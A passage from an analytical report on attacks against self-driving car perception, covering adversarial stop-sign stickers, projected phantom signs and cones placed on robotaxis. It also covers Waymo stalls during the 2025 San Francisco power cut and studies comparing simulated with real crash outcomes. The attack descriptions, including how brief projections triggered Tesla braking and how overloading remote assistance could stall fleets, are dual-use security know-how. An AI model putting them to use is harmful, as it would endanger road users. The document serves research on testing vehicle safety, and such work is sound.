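| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

But memory does not explain all the results from the cars. The car that forgot signs still resisted all six stickers. The car that was fooled did remember signs, so the two stickers must have hidden the sign during the whole slow approach.

The low speed probably made the attacks look weaker than they would be on a road. If a car can detect a sign from 30 metres and needs one second to store it, it has about 13 chances to do so at 5 mph but only two at 35 mph. A sticker that works 80 per cent of the time at each chance would then hide the sign in 5 per cent of approaches at 5 mph and in 65 per cent at 35 mph. The test site could have made the attacks look stronger, because a real stop sign may be on the car's map and a temporary sign on a car park roof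 is not.

### Projected phantoms

A fake sign or pedestrian can fool an advanced driver-assistance system (ADAS) even if it appears only briefly. In *Phantom of the ADAS*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020) tested this on a Tesla Model X and on the Mobileye 630, a commercial driver-assistance device. Tesla's Autopilot braked for a pedestrian projected onto the road, and the Mobileye issued a false notification for a projected road sign.

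According to *The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)*, which summarises a Wired article, showing an image for 0.42 seconds was enough for the Tesla and 0.125 seconds for the Mobileye. At 20 frames per second, 0.42 seconds is about eight frames, more than the three or four consecutive detections that the trackers in Apollo and Autoware need to start a track.

Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2021), in *Demo*, inserted a stop sign into nine consecutive frames (half a second) of a McDonald's advertisement. They played it on a 42-inch television in the middle of a campus road, as a stand-in for a digital billboard. A Tesla driving on Autopilot stopped in the road. Its depth sensors could have shown that the sign was a flat picture, but the software followed the camera, which amounts to a fusion rule that keeps an object only one sensor reports.

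These tests show that a complete production car can brake for an image, whereas most attack studies only simulate this. The tests don't give a success rate. No other car was following, so they provide no evidence about rear-end collisions. The cars had 2020 hardware. Operators such as Cruise, then a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, pointed out that vehicles with more automation also use LiDAR, which such images do not affect.

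### Needless braking without an attacker

Some cars brake unnecessarily even when nobody attacks them. In *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (2023), Tesla users described sudden hard braking, commonly called phantom braking. According to the study, phantom braking is linked to Tesla's move from radar to cameras alone and may lead to more rear-end collisions. Some drivers temporarily stopped using the automation because of it.

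Robotaxis have braked at bad moments too. *Savvy* (2024), a paper on software architecture for automated vehicles, lists a 2022 incident in San Francisco in which a Cruise car turned left in front of an oncoming Toyota Prius and braked hard in the junction. Stopping there leaves the car in the other driver's path, so even a cautious reaction can be dangerous.

These accounts show that cars brake needlessly on ordinary roads, but not how often it happens per kilometre driven or how many cases end in a crash. Without those figures, nobody can tell how much an attack would add to the ordinary risk. A driver whose Tesla brakes for a projected pedestrian might also mistake the attack for ordinary phantom braking.

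### Cones on bonnets

The best-documented deliberate interference with robotaxis used traffic cones rather than adversarial patterns. In July 2023, the activist group Safe Street Rebel, which opposed the expansion of Cruise's and Waymo's services, put cones on the bonnets of both companies' cars and published a video of the method, as Taylor (2023) reported in *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis*. The cars stopped and stayed there until a technician came to reset them, according to KSL TV's *San Francisco activists use orange cones to thwart robotaxis*. In a post on 23 July, the group described stalling two Cruise cars at opposite ends of a block.

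Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, joined the activists on their fourth night out in a week and reported that the cars treat cones as signs of an emergency. The companies did not tell KQED, the local public broadcaster, why a cone disables a car. At the time, Waymo ran about 100 cars in the city and Cruise ran 100 by day and 300 at night, so a small group could affect a noticeable share of them.

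Stopping a robotaxi by putting a cone on its bonnet differs slightly from stopping Apollo and Autoware with boxes and bicycles in simulation. The simulated cars could have driven on safely, but a car should not drive with a cone on its bonnet. A human driver would get out and remove the cone in seconds. The robotaxi is vulnerable because it has nobody on board to do this.

In November 2026, a man in Denver was stopping his Toyota Corolla in front of Waymos, boxing them in with traffic cones and throwing eggs at them, according to Tangermann (2026) in *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones*. Seven eggings in October cost the company about 2,000 dollars. According to the French report *Un homme s'est lancé à la poursuite des Waymo à Denver*, Waymo attributes at least 30 incidents to him and wants him prosecuted. The district attorney's office declined to bring charges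 because it saw no damage, but the authorities were looking for another legal way to stop him.

### The power cut of December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to almost a third of San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights across the city. Waymo's cars stalled in junctions, and the company suspended its service at 5:55 p.m. The most detailed account is *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency (SFMTA) filed with the California Public Utilities Commission, the state regulator.

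Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymos drove in the affected area. They stalled for more than two minutes 1,593 times, or about twice per car. In 96 per cent of cases the car eventually drove on by itself, and in the other 64 or so someone had to retrieve it. In KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), a Waymo spokesman gives matching figures of 62 retrievals by Waymo staff or tow trucks and two by first responders. The city's records, however, show that first responders moved at least four cars.

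Some stalls delayed emergency services and public transport. A Waymo blocked an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late, and another blocked a fire engine on its way to a burning building. Firefighters at the substation had to move a Waymo before more units could get through. A public transport vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one stayed on the line for 53 minutes, mostly on hold.

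Waymo says its cars recognised the problem correctly but were too cautious. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, and made so many requests that a backlog formed. Waymo had introduced these checks during its early deployment, when it had far fewer cars. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the mobile network also failed, which may have cut some cars off from the remote staff. Fortune (2025) reported that Philip Koopman, a vehicle safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, called the event an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars.

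Remote help can therefore free one stalled car quickly but still fail when many stall at once. In March 2026, Waymo said it had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide. If each request takes one minute, 70 operators need about 12 minutes to answer one request from each of 829 cars, even if no cars in other cities need help. An attacker who made many cars ask for help at once could create the same queue.

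Waymo told its cars to pull over and brought them back to depots in waves. It then updated the software so that cars receive information about regional power cuts and cross dark junctions more decisively. At a city hearing in March, it could not say how many extra staff it had hired. Since 1 July 2026, a California law has required driverless car operators to staff a phone line where first responders can reach a person within 30 seconds.

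### Stalls and recalls in 2026

Waymos later stalled in situations that had little to do with traffic lights. On 1 March, one blocked an ambulance responding to a mass shooting in Austin, Texas. After the 4 July fireworks in San Francisco, dozens got stuck in heavy traffic, and some ran out of battery and had to wait for a tow truck, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*. Waymo blamed the congestion. One car caught fire after driving over a firework, but nobody was hurt. Trock (2026), in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*, reported that the cars blocked traffic for hours, and the mayor took the matter to the state.

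In November, several Waymos stalled when heavy rain flooded San Francisco's streets, according to Slashdot's *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded* (2026). Smaller cases rarely appear in regulators' files. In Motor1's *‘The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won’t Move’*, one driver said that two Waymos had blocked a traffic light for 50 minutes before she called the police.

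The cars have also shown too little caution. In the same month, California banned Waymo from its freeways after a string of incidents, including one in which a car tried to pass a rolling police roadblock. Waymo then recalled its robotaxis for a software update because they had trouble with closed freeway lanes and with junctions where police direct traffic, according to Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*. Making the cars less cautious at dark junctions therefore carries risk, as would a smaller safety margin around boxes.

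None of these 2026 events involved an attacker, but they show that a robotaxi that stops needlessly can block a street for much longer than the few seconds most simulations cover.

### Crashes attributed to an attack

None of the incidents above is a crash attributed to a deliberate attack on perception. In a summary posted by the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR, 2020) in January 2020, the researchers who later published the phantom tests wrote that attacks requiring someone to approach the scene had "not yet been encountered in the wild" because the attacker risked exposure. That statement is almost seven years old, and far more automated cars are on the road now.

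Even if a full search of crash reports found no such case, it would prove only a little. The number of recorded cases to expect is

attempts × share that cause a crash × share that investigators recognise as attacks

Nobody knows how many people have tried such attacks, so the figures here are invented. Suppose there had been 200 attempts, 10 per cent caused a crash, and investigators recognised 5 per cent of those crashes as attacks. We would expect one recorded case, with a 37 per cent chance of finding none. With 20,000 attempts, we would expect 100 cases, and finding none would be almost impossible. The absence of recorded cases would therefore make a large campaign of effective attacks unlikely, but it would not show that a single attack is unlikely to work.

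Attacks are hard to recognise because ordinary failures look much the same. *Savvy* lists a crash in which a Tesla on Autopilot was following a car that swerved around a stopped fire engine. The Tesla sped up and hit the fire engine. *Savvy* also cites the investigation of a test car that hit a pedestrian. The car's sensors registered her 6 seconds before impact, but the software classified her as an unknown object, then a vehicle, then a bicycle, and decided to brake only 1.3 seconds before impact. Researchers have deliberately caused similar label changes to make a tracker lose an object. An investigator who saw only the sequence of labels after a crash could not tell whether a pattern on someone's clothes had caused the changes.

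Reporting is also incomplete. SFMTA counted 42 incidents with automated vehicles during the power cut, compared with six on the previous Saturday, but it considers its counts far too low because staff were busy with the emergency. It keeps these records to support city services, not to evaluate the cars. Waymo counted 1,593 stalls but claims confidentiality for the detailed data on each one, so the city does not know how long most of them lasted or where they happened. With records this incomplete, the city is unlikely to notice a single needless stop that someone caused with a projector.

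Cases involving cones and eggs are on record partly because they leave visible evidence and the people responsible often want publicity. A sticker can come off a sign after a crash, and a projected figure disappears when the projector is switched off. The car's camera images could still show either one, so whether investigators recognise an attack depends largely on whether the car saved those images and the company hands them over.

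## Whether simulated crashes predict real ones

Accident records are too incomplete to confirm or refute simulated crash rates. Researchers can instead run the same test in a simulator and with a real vehicle. Any difference between the results is due to the reality gap.

Such a comparison can test whether a simulator correctly predicts crash rates, the ranking of attacks, and the mechanism behind the crashes. Suppose a simulated car hits a pedestrian in nine of ten runs with patch A and three of ten with patch B, while on a test track it does so in four of ten runs with A and one of ten with B. The simulator got the crash rates wrong but ranked the patches correctly. If the car crashed in both settings because its tracker never started following the pedestrian, the simulator also got the mechanism right. These predictions can fail separately. For example, printing might dull patch A's colours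 more than patch B's and reverse the ranking, even though both patches still work by keeping the tracker from starting a track.

### The correlation reported for PASS

In 2022, Shen and colleagues made the best-known case for simulation with PASS, the platform they used to test stop-sign attacks. PASS connects driving software to the SVL simulator and lets researchers load a patch into the scene, alter sensor data or replace a module. The team also has two vehicles with automated-driving sensors, which it uses mainly to make the simulation more realistic.

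To check the simulator's realism, the researchers printed a stop sign with the ShapeShifter attack on it and fixed it to a portable sign on a closed road. A car drove towards the sign at 10 mph from 300 feet (91 metres) away, and an iPhone behind the windscreen filmed the approach. They recorded 20 drives with the sign in different places, plus one simulated drive on a similar road. They then ran the detector, Faster R-CNN, on all the footage and compared its confidence in the sign frame by frame.

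The Pearson correlation between the simulated drive and each real one averaged 0.75 and ranged from 0.62 to 0.80. A value of 1 means two series rise and fall in exact proportion, and 0 means they have no linear relation. Values above 0.5 are commonly considered strong, and Shen and colleagues conclude that the simulator is faithful enough for this kind of security test.

The figure is weaker support than it sounds, because a constant difference between simulated and real scores doesn't affect a correlation. If the detector's confidence were always 0.25 higher on the road than in the simulator, the correlation would be 1. But with the team's threshold of 0.3, the detector would miss any sign that scored between 0.1 and 0.25 in the simulator, yet detect it on the road, where it would score between 0.35 and 0.5.

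The sign also grows in the image during every approach, and a detector's confidence depends heavily on an object's size, so two approaches may correlate simply because the car gets closer in both. Correlating the real drives with a simulated drive past an ordinary stop sign would show how much of the 0.75 is due to this, but the team reports no such control. It also doesn't report how well the 20 real drives correlate with one another. The simulator would be almost as good a guide as another real drive if two real drives typically correlated at 0.8, but it would be missing a lot if they correlated at 0.98.

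The test covers one attack, one detector and one speed, and it compares only detector scores. No automated car drove towards the printed sign. In the simulator, the attack had worked only at 10 mph, and the team could have tested that prediction on the road. Detector scores alone don't show whether an attack will succeed. In *PASS*, Hu, Shen and colleagues describe a contest on an early version of the platform in which teams tried to hide a truck from a simulated car. One patch fooled the detector more than 60 per cent of the time, but the car's tracker kept following the truck and there was no crash.

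Shen and colleagues also reproduced the published results of two attacks in the simulator. ShapeShifter worked at 12 of 15 combinations of distance and angle, compared with 11 of 15 in the original physical tests, and only one combination gave a different result. RP2 hid the sign in 66.4 per cent of frames within 30 feet, close to the published 63.5 per cent. These checks avoid the problem with constant differences, and they are better evidence that a rendered patch can fool a detector about as often as a printed one. The team could not reproduce the third attack, SIB, and instead sampled the detector's misses from the published rates, so SIB provides no such evidence.

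They also argue that a simulator is just another environment and that a practical attack should work in more than one. This is a fair demand on an attacker who claims that a patch works everywhere. But a patch's failure in simulation is not reassuring, because an attacker needs the patch to work on only one street.

### How a simulator can err in either direction

A simulator differs from a road in many ways, most of which can make an attack look stronger or weaker than it is.

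| Difference | The attack looks too strong if | The attack looks too weak if |
|---|---|---|
| Light | the patch shows its exact colours whatever the sun does | rendered daylight bleaches colours that a matt print would keep |
| Camera | clean images preserve a fine pattern that a real lens would blur | real noise would also lower the detector's confidence in the object |
| Tyres and brakes | the car brakes for a phantom harder than a real car could | the car stops in a shorter distance than a real one on a wet road |
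| Timing | the software processes more images per second, so a tracker drops an object sooner | the software processes more images per second, so a tracker picks up an object sooner |
| Traffic | the scripted car behind never swerves | the scripted car behind always keeps its distance |
| Repeat runs | the only run happens to end in a crash | the only run happens to end safely |

Both effects of light occurred in the patch tests on the CARLA agents, first with the simulated daylight and then with lighting effects switched off.

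Braking is easier to calculate. Suppose an attack hides a stop sign until a car at 35 mph is 25 metres from the line. Braking at 6.0 metres per second squared, the simulated car needs 20 metres and stops in time. On a wet street where the tyres allow only 4.0, a real car needs 30 metres and stops 5 metres past the line. When an attack causes a needless stop, the simulation can instead overstate the danger. In the early LiDAR-spoofing test where Apollo stopped within a second, a real car would have needed about 6 metres more, giving the driver behind that much more room.

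Simulators can also hide delays. CARLA has a mode in which the simulated world pauses until the driving software has finished with each image, whereas a real car keeps moving while its software runs. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (Nguyen, Lee and Husain, 2026) allows the network on its small cars 33 milliseconds per image. If a real car at 35 mph processes only 10 images a second instead of 20, it travels 62 metres instead of 31 before its tracker drops an object after 40 misses, which makes it harder for an attack to delete a track. The car also travels 6 metres instead of 3 while the tracker collects four detections, which helps an attack that keeps a track from starting.

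Chance limits how well even a perfect simulator can predict a single run. If a car crashes with probability p in both settings, one simulated run and one real run have the same outcome with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

If each run ends in a crash with probability p, two independent runs have the same outcome 98 per cent of the time for p = 0.99 and 82 per cent for p = 0.9, but only 50 per cent for p = 0.5. Researchers therefore have to compare crash rates over many runs when an attack only just works.

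### One small car tested in four ways

The most informative direct comparison does not involve attacks. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, drove a small model car around indoor tracks with two obstacles and repeated the drives in three partly or fully simulated set-ups:

- *Software-in-the-loop:* the simulator supplies both the sensor data and the car's motion.
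- *Vehicle-in-the-loop:* the real car moves around the room, but its software receives rendered images and depth data for the car's current position.
- *Mixed reality:* the real car uses its real sensors, and the simulator inserts virtual obstacles into their data.

They tested two driving systems, an end-to-end camera network trained on 50 laps of real driving in the same room and a modular system that found obstacles with a LiDAR-like depth sensor. The table shows how many runs ended in a collision or with the car off the road.

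| System and track | Real | Mixed reality | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Software-in-the-loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera network, obstacles on straights | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera network, obstacles at a bend | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Camera network, new room | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | not run | 0 of 3 |
| Modular system, obstacles on straights | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
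| Modular system, obstacles at a bend | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Modular system, new room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not run | 0 of 3 |

The pure simulation matched the real car only in the rows where neither ever failed. In one of the other three rows, it produced failures that the real car didn't have, and in the other two it missed real failures. The totals were still similar, with 5 failures in 29 simulated runs and 7 in 29 real ones. A simulator can therefore produce a realistic overall crash rate while being wrong about every scenario with a crash.

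The false alarms probably came from the rendered images, which looked unlike the real ones the network had learned from. On a measure of structural similarity to real images, where identical images score 1, the rendered images scored 0.21 and mixed-reality images scored 0.93. The simulated car also moved inaccurately, turning left in a circle 45 per cent too tight and stopping in 12 per cent less distance than the real car. This does not explain the false alarms, because the camera network still steered the car off the track in all five runs at the bend when vehicle-in-the-loop tests removed the steering error.

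Perception also caused the modular system's failures. When the team gave the planner the obstacles' true positions, the car completed all eight runs at the bend, both on the real track and in simulation. The average difference between the real and simulated paths shrank from 1.37 to 0.25 metres. Given the same information, the planner and controller behaved much the same in both settings.

Mixed reality matched the real failure count in all six rows, and in it the modular system hit the same obstacle as on the real track. The match at four failures in eight runs was partly luck, since a system with a true failure rate of 50 per cent has only a 27 per cent chance of failing exactly four times in eight. The small sample, the toy-sized car and the simulator's plain graphics limit the study, and Lambertenghi and colleagues acknowledge that the graphics may have exaggerated the gap.

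A simulator can be wrong about how a car drives without an attack, which distorts the baseline for measuring an attack's effect. At the bend, the simulated camera network failed every time even without one, so an attack could not have raised its failure rate. Mixed reality would probably help less with adversarial patches than with ordinary obstacles. The real camera would capture the room, but the simulator would still draw the patch, and the attack's success depends on the patch's exact colours and edges.

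### Agents that learned to drive in the simulator

Unlike the small car's camera network, most end-to-end agents in attack studies were trained in CARLA, so real images differ from their training data more than simulated ones do. Their simulated crashes can't be compared directly with real ones, because an engineer would have to retrain the agents on real images before they could drive on a road, and the retrained network might respond differently to the same patch.

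Even small changes within CARLA affect these agents. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) paired 100 ordinary routes with 100 that had the same location and traffic but one unfamiliar element, such as an animal in place of a pedestrian. The language-model agent SimLingo successfully completed 79 per cent of the ordinary routes and 55 per cent of the altered ones. In the most extreme scenario, a wall blocked the road, usually printed with a life-size picture of a road. The four best agents, one of which had LiDAR, scored zero on these routes and close to 100 on the matching ordinary ones.

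Nobody had optimised the picture against these agents. A crash in CARLA may therefore happen because of something the agent never learned. This is another reason to test an unoptimised control patch. Gerstenecker and colleagues do not claim that their results transfer to real roads.

### How rarely studies compare crashes

The small-car study could be an exception, so I also consulted a wider review. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) covers 235 peer-reviewed studies from 2018 onward that measure or try to reduce the gap between simulation and reality. It uses "false confidence" for cases where a simulator misses a failure that occurs in reality, and "false alarm" for cases where it shows a failure that does not. The review cites earlier work in which failures from simulation carried over only partly to a physical platform, and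 different simulators gave different results for the same driver-assistance system.

The review gives no overall rate at which simulated and real tests agree, and few of its studies report the data needed to calculate one. While 107 compare sensor data or perception, only 34 report safety outcomes, 26 of them collision rates. Only eight report pass-or-fail results or how often a driver had to take over. These figures count reported metrics, so not all of those studies compared a simulated outcome with a real one. Only three studies cover perception, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes together, and researchers would need all four to trace a difference in the images through to a crash.

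Perception scores are a poor substitute for this. The review points out that more realistic images may not change how a car drives, while a small timing error can change a test's result if the car only just brakes in time. Agreement between two simulators doesn't show that either is right, because both may make the same simplification.

In their review, Lambertenghi and colleagues call for benchmarks of paired simulated and real runs that report every combination of outcomes. A single agreement rate is not enough because it doesn't separate those combinations.

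| 100 paired tests | Real crash | No real crash |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated crash | 5 | 10 |
| No simulated crash | 5 | 80 |

Simulated and real tests had the same outcome in 85 per cent of cases, mostly because neither produced a crash. But only a third of the simulated crashes also occurred in reality, and half of the real crashes did not occur in simulation.

The review did not search for attacks, and its findings probably understate the problem for them. Ordinary driving software has to recognise cars in many kinds of light, so it tolerates some differences between rendered and real images. An attacker tunes a patch to a network's precise response, so differences that would not matter for an ordinary car may make the patch ineffective.

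### Hybrid platforms and generated scenes

Some newer tools connect simulated attack tests to physical vehicles. *MetAdv* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a platform built on CARLA that includes 23 attacks on image data and 10 that put patterns on objects. It works with the driving systems Apollo and openpilot, two small laboratory vehicles, and commercial cars from makers including Tesla, Xiaomi and XPeng. A test can start in software, move to hardware and finish with a real vehicle. The platform also records drivers' eye movements, brain activity and takeovers.

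Equipment like this could show whether simulated attacks predict real ones, since it can run the same attack at each stage. The paper is a short demonstration and reports no such comparison. It is also unclear from the paper how much the vehicle stage would improve realism. Liu and colleagues say that the lowest layer passes control commands from the simulation to a physical vehicle. If the software still receives rendered images at that stage, the set-up resembles the vehicle-in-the-loop tests with the small car, which corrected the car's motion but not the false alarms at the bend.

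Another approach is to make the images more realistic. Neural rendering reconstructs a real street from recorded images so that a virtual camera can view it from new positions. Generative models repaint simulated images or create new ones. Of the studies in the 2026 review that try to reduce the gap, 14 use diffusion models, 12 use generative adversarial networks and six use neural rendering. Comma.ai already trains openpilot's driving model in a simulator of this kind.

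These methods raise particular problems for attack tests. A model that repaints an image to look natural may smooth away an adversarial patch because the patch looks unnatural. It could also invent details that weaken or strengthen the attack. A reconstructed street is most reliable near the path of the car that recorded it, and according to the 2026 review, matching the recording is weak evidence of accuracy once the simulated car leaves that path. An attack that steers the car out of its lane makes it do so. Researchers could check for both problems by photographing a printed patch from positions off the recorded path and comparing the detector's output on the photographs with its output on the generated images.

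### Crashes, rankings and mechanisms

The comparisons give little evidence that a run that crashes in a simulator would also crash on a road. In the small-car study, the pure simulation was wrong about every scenario with failures. PASS compared detector scores but not crashes.

The closest evidence for attacks comes from the two tests on real cars running openpilot. Zhou and colleagues used a Lexus, and Sato and colleagues used a Toyota Camry. Both cars crashed under attack, as simulated cars had in the same studies. Both teams introduced the attack inside the software, so the tests support the claim that a perception error can cause a crash, but they don't show whether a printed patch would cause the error.

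Researchers have hardly tested whether simulators rank attacks correctly. In the checks on PASS, ShapeShifter had a higher success rate than RP2 both in the simulator and in the original tests, but two attacks would fall in the right order by chance half the time. Their rates also came from different detectors and measures. A test with five attacks would be much more convincing, because a perfect match would occur by chance only once in 120 times. It would need enough runs to tell the attacks apart, since a difference between eight crashes in ten runs and five in ten could easily be due to chance.

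Tests with the small car give a reason to doubt that simulated crashes predict real ones, although they compared driving systems rather than attacks. At the bend on the real track, the camera network failed in none of its five runs, while the modular system failed in four of eight. The simulation reversed this result, with the camera network failing in all five runs and the modular system in none of eight.

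Simulation findings about mechanisms have the best support, especially for the software that comes after perception. The small car's planner avoided the obstacles in both simulation and reality when it had their correct positions. Given Wan and colleagues' recording of real boxes beside a real lane, Autoware's planner decided to stop, as it had in the simulator. These matches are expected because a planner or tracker runs the same code in both settings and responds the same way to the same input. A simulation can therefore show fairly reliably that a tracker keeps following an object through six frames in which it isn't detected, or that a planner brakes for a phantom obstacle.

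That holds only if the real car has the same software. Tests on production cars found that several keep a stop sign in memory until they have passed it, a safeguard that the software tested in simulation did not have. Mechanisms that depend on the image itself are also much less certain to carry over to real cars. The two teams that filmed the same type of stop-sign patch outdoors got opposite results, so a simulator with one virtual camera could match at most one of them.
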